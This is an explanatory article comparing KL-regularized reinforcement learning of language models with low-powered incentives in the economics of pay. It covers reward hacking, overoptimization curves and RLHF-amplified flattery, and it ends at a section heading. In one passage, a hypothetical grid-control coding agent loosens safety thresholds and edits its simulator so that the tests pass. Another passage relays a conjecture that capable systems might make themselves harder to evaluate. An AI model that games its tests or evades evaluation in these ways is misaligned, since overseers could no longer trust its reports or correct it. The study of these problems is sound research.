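# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as a form of weak incentive

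## Weak incentives for people and penalties in training

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a model, today usually a language model, to earn a high score while keeping its behaviour close to what it was before training. The score comes from a second model, which developers build to imitate human judgement. The imitation is never exact, and a language model that maximizes the score without restraint tends to produce responses that score well but are of little use. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the behaviour departs from its starting point. "KL" stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the penalty's measure of departure in 1951.

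Economists who study pay know a similar problem. An employer who can measure only part of a job, and who attaches a large bonus to that part, will get more of it at the expense of the rest. One remedy is to make the bonus small or to drop it. The KL penalty also reduces the influence of an imperfect score on training, which raises the questions of whether it is a weak incentive in the economists' sense and whether economists' reassuring findings about weak incentives carry over to trained models.

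### Pay when part of the job goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard statement of the economic argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with a problem in the older theory, which held that employers limit performance pay mainly because it puts risk on workers who dislike risk. That theory could not easily explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

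Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Suppose a school can test basic skills but has no good test for curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to write and speak well. Supporters of the bonus expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to shift time from untested skills to drill. Teachers can also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found to have given her classes the answers to statewide test questions to raise her own rating.

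Workers have to divide their attention among tasks, and the more a teacher gives to one task, the harder it is to give any to another. A bonus on test scores makes an hour of drill more rewarding, so the teacher gives up more by spending that hour on an essay. An employer can normally encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for competing tasks. If nobody can measure essay-writing, the school can't reward it directly, so it has to lower the test bonus to get more of it.

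In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not his courtesy or care, and they assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing. Any positive bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all his attention there, because the rest of the job pays nothing. With a flat fee, he has no reason to favor one task over another, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner wishes. The flat fee is best even if the builder does not mind risk.

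The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks compete for a person's effort. If practice in basic skills makes the higher ones easier to teach, the case for a bonus is stronger. The second is that people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker enjoys working up to some limit and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. Otherwise, a flat wage would produce no work. Any comparison with machine training needs a counterpart to this effort that people make without a bonus.

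They offer patterns from industry as evidence. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of near-identical chain-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In their account, the chain keeps the manager's incentives weak so that he does not neglect the store's long-run value, which is hard to measure. The pattern fits the theory but falls short of testing it.

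The term "low-powered" incentive, for such muted pay, comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he calls an incentive "high-powered" when a person keeps the net revenue that his own efforts help to produce, as a small business owner does. His example of a low-powered incentive is the cost-plus contract, under which the buyer covers the supplier's costs and adds a fee. The relevant chapter grew out of his 1984 article, *The incentive limits of firms*. Williamson considered a firm that buys a supplier, keeps the old owner on as manager and lets him continue to collect the division's net receipts. The manager no longer owns the machines, so he runs them hard and leaves the maintenance to his successor. Foreseeing this, the firm pays him a salary and monitors him instead. Williamson argued that the salary also removes much of the manager's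 reason to cut costs and innovate, which helps to explain why one giant firm does not do everything.

### Training on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is itself a policy, since it assigns a probability to every response it could make to a prompt. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error so that actions with a high reward become more probable.

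Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers estimate one from human choices. They sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a neural network, the *reward model*, to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person will pick. Usually, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, a response that scores 1 point higher is picked about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is picked about 95 per cent of the time. This score is the *learned reward*, or proxy reward. The *true reward* is what the developers actually want. They cannot observe it directly, so researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place in experiments.

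In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the software samples responses from the current policy, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes PPO (proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that keeps each update small) as a common way to do this. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

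The learned reward is always partly wrong. The most immediate reason is that people compared only a limited set of responses, mostly ones that an earlier version of the model produced. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the changing policy moves into regions where the reward model is less reliable and further optimization amplifies the errors there. People also make mistakes when they compare responses. If raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but false one, the reward model will score pleasing answers too highly and the policy will learn to produce them.

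A deeper reason is that designers cannot specify in advance everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, because drafting is costly, and because some things that matter cannot be proved in court. Reward designers face similar problems. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, nobody foresaw that the boat could collect points by circling the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they apply the teacher's problem to machines. In a self-driving car, arriving quickly is easy to reward but considerate driving is hard to reward, so a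 deliberately weak reward for speed may be the right choice.

Wang and Huang (2026) prove this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. No evaluation scores every aspect of quality, so a system that divides a limited budget of effort in response to the scores will put too little into the unscored aspects. The proof assumes that the system behaves as if it were dividing such a budget, which is the part of the economic model that most needs evidence for neural networks.

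*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high learned reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, as in the boat example. *Overoptimization* is a fall in true reward while the learned reward is still rising. Experiments with gold reward models have traced this pattern in some detail.

### KL divergence and three ways to restrain the push

The *reference policy* is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has departed from the reference policy π₀. For a given prompt it is

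D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: for each response take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each response by its new probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a model can answer a question either briefly or at length, and that the reference policy answers at length one time in ten. If training raises this to one time in two, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. If the model always answers at length, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy gave long answers only one time in a thousand, the divergence would be 2.76 nats for a model that gives them half the time and 6.91 for one that always does. If the trained model ever gives a response that has zero probability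 under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite. The divergence depends on how improbable the new behaviour was under the reference policy, not on whether long answers are worse.

In the regularized form of training, the policy maximizes the average learned reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The developers choose β, the *penalty coefficient*. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference in search of reward, so 1/β measures *incentive strength* and corresponds to the bonus rate in the comparison with pay.

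Three tools might do the work of a weak incentive:

- A KL penalty sets a charge on every departure from the reference policy, so that a gain in learned reward too small to cover the charge is not worth making.
- Early stopping ends the training after a limited number of updates, ideally before the policy has reached the responses that the reward model misjudges most badly.
- An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted separately, and developers can reward a response only as highly as the most sceptical of them does, so that a mistake in one model earns little.

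### The hope and the doubt

These tools might help because an incomplete objective does the most harm when it is optimized without limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about many features of the world, where resources are limited and the machine's reward covers only some of those features. The paper gives the exact conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely makes the person's utility arbitrarily low. This is the same problem as the teacher's, except that the machine does not tire.

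Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed reward over outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can patch this failure once they have seen it, but Marklund and colleagues estimate that ruling out every such failure in advance might require specifying millions or billions of terabytes of information about what the designers want. The theorem behind this rough figure assumes that the values of different outcomes, or at least of different clusters of outcomes, are independent, so knowing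 how a designer judges one disaster doesn't help predict how they would judge another. Critics could reasonably question this assumption. Random or simple behaviour is safe in this result and the danger comes from the agent's competence, which bears on the comparison with pay.

Schools, hospitals and firms routinely rely on incomplete measures. People game them, sometimes badly, but the damage is mostly limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that sensible employers do not attach strong incentives to a measure that leaves out much of the job. The hope is that a KL penalty, early stopping and ensembles are the counterpart of a modest bonus. If so, developers already have the same remedy, and a theorem about indefinite optimization describes a system that nobody needs to build. The argument that a flawed reward leads to catastrophe would then be much weaker.

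Marklund and colleagues, whose paper includes the grid example, also give mathematical support for this. They prove that, however little information the designers convey, there is some proxy reward and some level of pressure at which an agent under a KL penalty does better than the best policy chosen without knowing either the environment or the designers' wishes. The proof requires only that, among the policies that look equally good without that knowledge, some can turn out better than others. The result establishes that a useful middle setting exists for a suitable proxy, but not that one exists for every proxy, or where it lies for the proxy a developer is using.

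The simplest of several reasons for doubt is that a KL penalty does not correct errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage by limiting how far the policy can move from the original model. Within that distance, the policy still maximizes a flawed reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring responses, stronger optimization makes flattery more frequent. This happens both under a KL penalty and under best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest learned reward). Weaker optimization still increases flattery, but by less.

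The comparison with people is also open to doubt because norms, rather than weak pay, may be what limits their gaming. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a mover is paid for each box she carries across a room, and her contract doesn't mention a vase standing in the way. She walks around the vase because she expects that a court, her employer or her own conscience would count breaking it against her, so norms fill the gap in the contract. A robot with the same reward and no such norms knocks the vase over. On this view, a flat wage works because it leaves room for motives people already have. A trained model has whatever motives of this kind the reference policy contains, and a language model that has absorbed a great deal of human writing may contain a fair amount of them. How much, and how well they hold up in situations unlike those in the training text, is an empirical question.

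Finally, someone has to choose to keep the incentive weak. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model chooses a muted bonus because it serves the employer best. An AI developer may weigh the choice differently because, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, restraint also limits what the system can achieve. Developers can also omit the KL penalty. The same 2026 paper that calls it a hedge cites recent large-scale training that succeeded without an explicit one. In one of its examples, the reward came from explicit rules, which may leave less error to guard against than a reward fitted to human choices.

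## The KL penalty written as a pay contract

The KL-regularized training objective has a closed-form solution, so it can be compared exactly with a pay contract. The solution also specifies how the model behaves when the incentive is zero. The economic argument needs this baseline, which for people is their behaviour under a fixed wage.

### The policy that the penalty produces

Fix a prompt, and write r(y) for the learned reward of a response y. Among all possible policies, the one that maximizes the average learned reward minus β times the KL divergence is

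π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The optimal probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z. Z is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Turning the formula around gives r(y) = β · ln[ Z · π\*(y) / π₀(y) ]. Put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π, and the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

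β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π is π\*, so π\* is the only best policy. The proof requires Z to be finite, which can fail when the errors in the reward have heavy tails.

Physicists know the formula as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. Real training only approximates this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and similar algorithms optimize surrogates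 for the objective, so a training run may not reach π\*, the optimum of the penalized objective.

Under the formula, the odds of one response against another are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If the model that answers at length one time in ten gets one point more for long answers, then with β = 1 the odds of a long answer rise from 1:9 by a factor of 2.72, and 23 per cent of answers are long. With β = 0.5 the share is 45 per cent, and with β = 0.25 it is 86 per cent.

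This calculation depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. β matters only through its ratio to the reward. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes, one can absorb β into the reward, and doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. A value of β therefore means little until one knows the scale of the reward. With β = 0.1, scoring 0.01 points more than another response raises a response's relative odds by about 10 per cent, while scoring a whole point more multiplies them by about 22,000.

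### From the objective to a bonus

Dividing the objective by β does not change which policy is best, and gives

(1/β) · average learned reward − KL divergence.

The KL-regularized objective, divided by β, describes a worker who is paid 1/β for each point of measured output and bears a cost of one unit for each nat of departure from what he would have done anyway.

| Pay contract | KL-regularized training |
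|---|---|
| Measured output | Learned reward |
| Bonus rate | Incentive strength, 1/β |
| Cost of effort | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| What the worker does without a bonus | The reference policy |
| Fixed wage | A constant added to every reward, which has no effect |

Textbook contract models usually assume a quadratic cost of effort. A worker chooses effort e, output is e plus luck, the bonus is b for each unit of output, and effort costs him e²/2. He increases his effort until a little more would cost him as much as it earns, which happens at e = b.

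KL training reproduces this case exactly when the measured quality of responses is normally distributed. Suppose quality x has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) under the reference policy, and the learned reward is x itself. Multiplying this distribution by exp(x/β) and normalizing gives another normal distribution with the same variance, centred on 1/β. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means. Raising average quality by m therefore requires a KL divergence of m²/2, and the best choice is m = 1/β. This shifted distribution is optimal among all distributions, including wider and lopsided ones, so the quadratic penalty follows from the optimization and need not be assumed.

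### When a weaker push helps

An invented example shows how weak pressure can be the right choice. Each response has a quality q and a degree of gaming g, which are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy. The learned reward is q + 0.5g, so it increases with quality but also gives some credit for gaming. The designers want quality and dislike departures from g = 0 in either direction, especially large ones, so the true reward is q − g².

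Write s for the incentive strength 1/β. The best policy raises average quality by s and average gaming by 0.5s, and leaves the spread of both unchanged. Its KL divergence is half the sum of the two squared shifts, or 0.625s². The average of g² rises by the square of the shift in g, which is 0.25s², so the gain in true reward over the reference policy is

s − 0.25s².

| Incentive strength s | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward |
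|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 7.5 | −3 |

True reward peaks at s = 2, returns to its starting level at s = 4 and is well below it at s = 6, while the learned reward rises linearly. Raising β from 1/6 to 1/2 works like the economists' muted bonus and would turn a loss of 3 in true reward into a gain of 1 without any change to the reward model.

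The result depends on how harm grows with gaming. Suppose instead that the harm is proportional to the amount of gaming, so the true reward is q − cg, where c is a constant. The gain is then s(1 − 0.5c). If c is 1, every increase in s helps and no penalty is needed. If c is 3, every positive s causes a loss, and a weaker incentive only reduces it. No value of β produces a gain, so it is best to offer no incentive.

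In both versions, differentiating the exponential formula shows that, as s rises, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and learned reward under the current policy. More pressure therefore helps when higher-scoring responses tend to be better and hurts when they tend to be worse. With squared harm, the covariance is 1 − 0.5s, which starts positive and reaches zero where true reward peaks. With proportional harm, it stays at 1 − 0.5c. A modest incentive therefore improves on both extremes only if the learned reward tracks true reward near the reference policy and runs against it further out. Whether it does depends on the reward model and the task, and the KL penalty does not bring it about.

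Designers may also lack the knowledge needed to choose the strength. If the reward model gave gaming a credit of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the best strength in the squared version would be 8 and the gain 4. As in the theory of pay, a better measure justifies a stronger bonus. But designers who believed the credit was 0.25 when it was 0.5 would set s to 8 and lose 8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point for three methods that steer a trained model as it answers, including best-of-n sampling. It shows that the expected true reward has at most one peak as the pressure rises and gives an algorithm for finding it, but the algorithm needs samples of the true reward for a one-time calibration.

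### Crowding out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects essays because drill and essays compete for her hours. A policy has no hours to divide, and under a KL penalty, competition between tasks comes instead from correlations already present in the reference policy. In the example above, quality and gaming are independent under the reference policy, so rewarding quality alone would leave gaming unchanged, however strong the incentive.

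Suppose that a response's detail, x₁, and clarity, x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, with a correlation of −0.5. If the learned reward is x₁, the exponential formula raises average detail by 1/β and lowers average clarity by 0.5/β. The reward doesn't penalize clarity, but clarity falls because the more detailed responses already tended to be less clear.

The policy lets clarity fall because holding it fixed would require a larger KL divergence for the same gain in detail. If m₁ and m₂ are the shifts in average detail and average clarity, the KL divergence is (2/3)(m₁² + m₁m₂ + m₂²). Raising detail by 1 with clarity unchanged gives a divergence of 0.67 nats, while raising it by 1 and letting clarity fall by 0.5 gives only 0.5. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) repeats the economic definition of substitutes as tasks for which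 effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The m₁m₂ term makes detail and clarity substitutes in this sense. If the correlation between them were positive, the term would change sign, the tasks would be complements, and a reward for detail alone would also improve clarity.

If designers can measure clarity, they can reward it. A reward of x₁ + 0.5x₂ keeps clarity at its reference level and still raises detail by 0.75/β. If they cannot measure it, they can only lower 1/β, which moves both averages back towards the reference policy. At 1/β = 0, designers get the reference model's clarity, just as a homeowner who pays a flat fee gets whatever courtesy the builder brings to the job. With this correlation, no value of β raises clarity above that level when only detail is rewarded.

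The example also shows a limit on how much weak pressure can help with crowding out. If the designers value a unit of clarity at v units of detail, the net gain is (1 − 0.5v)/β. More pressure is always better when v is below 2, and zero pressure is best when v is above 2. An intermediate amount is best only if the harm from lost clarity grows faster than the loss itself, as it does for Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, whose work is worthless if he takes no care.

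### KL as the cost of effort in economics

Some economists use the same KL cost to model people and firms. Most models of hidden effort let the worker choose a single number, such as hours of work. *Optimal Risk Sharing in the Presence of Moral Hazard* (Misumi, Nakamura and Takaoka, 2013) lets a firm choose the whole probability distribution of its results, and the firm's investor cannot observe that choice. The firm's cost is the KL divergence (also called relative entropy) between the chosen distribution and the one that would hold if it did nothing. Its best choice is that do-nothing distribution multiplied by the exponential of its utility from the contract, then normalized. This is the training formula with utility in place of r/β.

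For risk that builds up continuously as a random walk, Misumi and colleagues show that the cost becomes half the squared effort, added up over time. Cvitanić and Zhang had already used this quadratic cost in a 2007 model of pay without connecting it to relative entropy. The exponential solution also lets the investor work out the firm's actions from the terms of the contract, although she never sees those actions. In principle, reward designers could likewise work out π\* from the reference policy and the reward, but in practice no one can add up exp(r/β) over every possible response.

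This branch of theory gives no general support for weak incentives. Hebert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, studies how an entrepreneur should share a project's returns with an investor who worries about both lax effort and reckless risk. In his benchmark model, debt minimizes the losses from these problems. Krähmer (2025), in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, describes Hebert's cost of effort as a divergence, with KL as a special case. Under a debt contract the entrepreneur keeps everything the project earns above a fixed repayment, which is about as strong as an incentive can be. This does no harm because the parties care only about the project's return, and they can measure it. The case for a muted bonus therefore depends entirely on what goes unmeasured, and using a KL penalty does not strengthen it.

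Krähmer also sets out the condition that when an agent can choose any distribution of outcomes, its pay for each outcome must equal the marginal cost of making that outcome more likely, plus a constant. With a KL cost, the reward that produces a target policy π is β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant. So whatever the value of β, every policy that gives some probability to each response the reference allows is optimal for some reward, and a designer could in theory produce it. Designers fail to get the policy they want because they cannot specify its probability for each response.

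### Where the translation is loose

Working harder tires an employee, and the employer must pay him enough to make up for it or lose him. The burden of effort reduces the gain the two can share, which by itself limits the best bonus even when the employer measures output perfectly. A KL penalty represents no such loss to anyone. Designers add it to the objective, choose its size, and drop it when training ends. If the learned reward were exactly right, they could make 1/β as large as possible without losing anything. All the reasons for restraint in training must therefore come from flaws in the reward, including its failure to score qualities such as fluent language, which the penalty helps preserve.

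In the older theory of pay, a noisier measure calls for a smaller bonus because employees dislike risk. The policy also lacks this dislike, and under a KL penalty it gains from variation in the reward. If the learned reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with variance σ², the maximum of the penalized objective is the mean reward plus σ²/(2β). Variation from the reward model's mistakes raises this maximum as much as variation in real quality does, because the policy can move towards overrated responses. Designers therefore have to supply the caution that a risk-averse employee would already have.

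Finally, unlike a policy, a worker can leave. In the model of Misumi and colleagues, the investor must offer the firm at least as much as it could get elsewhere, and this requirement sets the general level of pay. Adding a constant to a policy's reward has no effect on the policy. Designers can also raise the bonus rate a thousandfold without spending more money. An employer has to pay the bonuses, so he has a reason to keep the rate moderate even when gaming is not a concern.

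### Multitask theory applied to AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the teacher's problem to machines by analogy. Marklund and colleagues cite Holmstrom and Milgrom as related work but prove their own results with other methods. Two papers from 2026 use the economic model formally.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes its best reply. The leader chooses the reward, and the follower is the KL-regularized policy. An appendix compares this game to a contract, with the reward as the payment and a cap on the reward as a limit on what the employer can pay. The paper calls 1/β the "reward strength".

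They worry that the incentive may be too weak. In their example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and a user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With 1/β = 1, training on the user's own values raises the share of neutral responses to only 23 per cent. If the designer instead reports 3 for the neutral response and 0 for the other, the share rises to 69 per cent, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two responses, this exaggeration has the same effect as tripling 1/β.

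When there are many responses, Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward under a cap B gives B to every response above some threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the average value that the resulting policy delivers, which varies by prompt. They also show that the cap limits the KL divergence to an amount proportional to B/β. In tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 judged responses produced with a smoothed version of this reward better than or tied with those produced without reshaping in about 67 per cent of comparisons. The theorem assumes that the user's values are known and correct, so gaming enters only through the choice of B, which the theorem doesn't determine and the designer still has to tune.

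Wang and Huang model a system that divides a fixed budget of effort, in terms that look closer to incentive strength. The designer gives each aspect of quality i a weight wᵢ, and an aspect that the evaluation covers also has a weight rᵢ in the score. The system behaves as if its own weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a scored aspect and (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unscored one. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives behaviour.

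Their Proposition 1, that unscored aspects get too little effort, holds for any λ above zero (except where the designer too would give an aspect none), and the designer always ends up worse off. The size of the effect depends strongly on λ. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, the quality of each grows with the square root of effort, and the score covers only one of them, at its correct weight. With λ = 0.5, the scored aspect gets 80 per cent of the effort instead of 50, and the designer loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value. With λ = 0.9, the scored aspect gets 99 per cent, and the loss is about 23 per cent.

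To predict the distortion in each aspect, Wang and Huang divide the system's weight on that aspect by the designer's weight. They propose computing this "distortion index" before deployment, since developers can differentiate a reward model to see what it responds to. If raters confuse pleasing answers with correct ones, for instance, the index predicts flattery. The index ranks aspects correctly if effort is equally productive in all of them. Their further claim, that a scored aspect gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below, does not follow. In the two-aspect case with λ = 0.5, suppose the score gives the covered aspect only 0.8 of its true weight. Its index is 0.9, yet it still gets 76 per cent of the effort, because the uncovered aspect has an index of 0.5. With a fixed budget, whether an aspect gets too much effort depends on how its index compares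 with the others.

Proposition 2 concerns systems that use tools. If pairs of tools interact, the number of things that can go well or badly grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, there are 55 for ten tools and 210 for twenty. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang argue that one overall score wouldn't solve this, because a single number covers a single dimension. This is doubtful, since in their own model a single score that weighted every aspect as the designer does would cause no distortion. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to put effort into making itself harder to evaluate, but they give only part of an argument for this.

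Maximizing reward minus β times KL is the same as maximizing λ times reward minus (1 − λ) times KL, with λ = 1/(1 + β), so λ resembles the incentive strength in a pay contract. But the reward competes with closeness to the reference policy under the KL penalty, and with the designer's true objective in the pay contract. At λ = 0, the system under the contract does exactly what the designer wants, while under the KL penalty (where 1/β = 0) it follows the reference policy. The two agree only if the reference policy already reflects the designer's priorities, in which case there was no need to train it.

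The difference matters for the case for weak incentives because in Wang and Huang's model any evaluation makes things worse, so the designer's best λ is always zero. The model therefore cannot represent the trade-off in the example with squared harm, where some pressure on a flawed reward improves the true reward but more pressure lowers it. Their advice on training is also the opposite of what the pay analogy suggests. Wang and Huang count RLHF among the ways to reduce λ, because they expect it to instil the designer's preferences, whereas in the KL contract harder training on the reward means a larger 1/β.

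They propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is evaluated and when it is not. They also propose testing whether any objective could account for a system's behaviour, by varying how many tokens it may use and how many each option takes, and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. They report neither experiment. Measuring λ would add information that β doesn't give, since a policy trained with almost no penalty on an accurate reward might behave the same whether or not anyone was scoring it.

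## How true reward rises and then falls as optimization increases

In the invented example with squared harm, true reward rose and then fell as the incentive grew stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this pattern systematically in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the same setting as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions.

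### A stand-in for human judgement

Fitting a curve to true reward takes many judgements, and human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the pairs to provide the learned reward, and kept the rest for testing.

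They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the learned reward, using both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. They set the reference policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

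One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

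### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write the gain in true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Their two coefficients appear here as a and b, because β already stands for the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a measures how much true reward rises with the first steps away from the reference policy, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

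| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| d at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| d where all gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is where ln d = a/b − 1. The gain returns to zero where the bracketed factor in the formula is zero. For best-of-n that happens at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak because KL is the square of d. For reinforcement learning it happens at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The invented example with squared harm follows the best-of-n curve exactly, with a = 1.26 and b = 0.4.

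Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. At twice the peak KL, best-of-n sampling keeps 83 per cent of its best gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92 per cent, whatever a and b are. But overshooting is much easier with reinforcement learning. Under best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so raising it from 3 nats to 6 takes about 1,100 samples instead of about 55. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run peaks after 1,000 steps, the formula predicts that it will have lost all its gain by about step 2,700.

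The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where the curve predicted the gold scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning curve after seeing the data, then checked it by fitting only the low-KL part and extending the curve. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removed the infinite slope but extrapolated worse. A power of d needed an extra coefficient, and its best fits were close to the logarithm.

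They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward. It eventually rises roughly in proportion to d and keeps rising after true reward starts to fall.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model lowers b. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could keep a the same for all reward models, so the whole effect of size showed up in b, which changed smoothly. Small changes in b matter a lot because it sits inside an exponential. If a is 1, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. (These values are illustrative.)

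More data also helps, once there is enough of it. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, barely better than guessing, and training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not need much less data to do noticeably better than guessing, although Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results contradict this. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, however each reached that loss.

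Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where true reward peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between learned and true reward. This is mildly reassuring to those who worry, as Marklund and colleagues do, that a flawed reward does more harm when the policy is more capable. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

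Developers often gather fresh comparisons partway through training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning curve to k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. The predicted gain then exceeds that of a single round of the same total distance by b·d·ln k. On the same assumptions, the best attainable gain is k times the single-round peak, which can't hold for large k. They say the formula must fail when the rounds become short enough, and they did not test it.

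### The penalty as a form of early stopping

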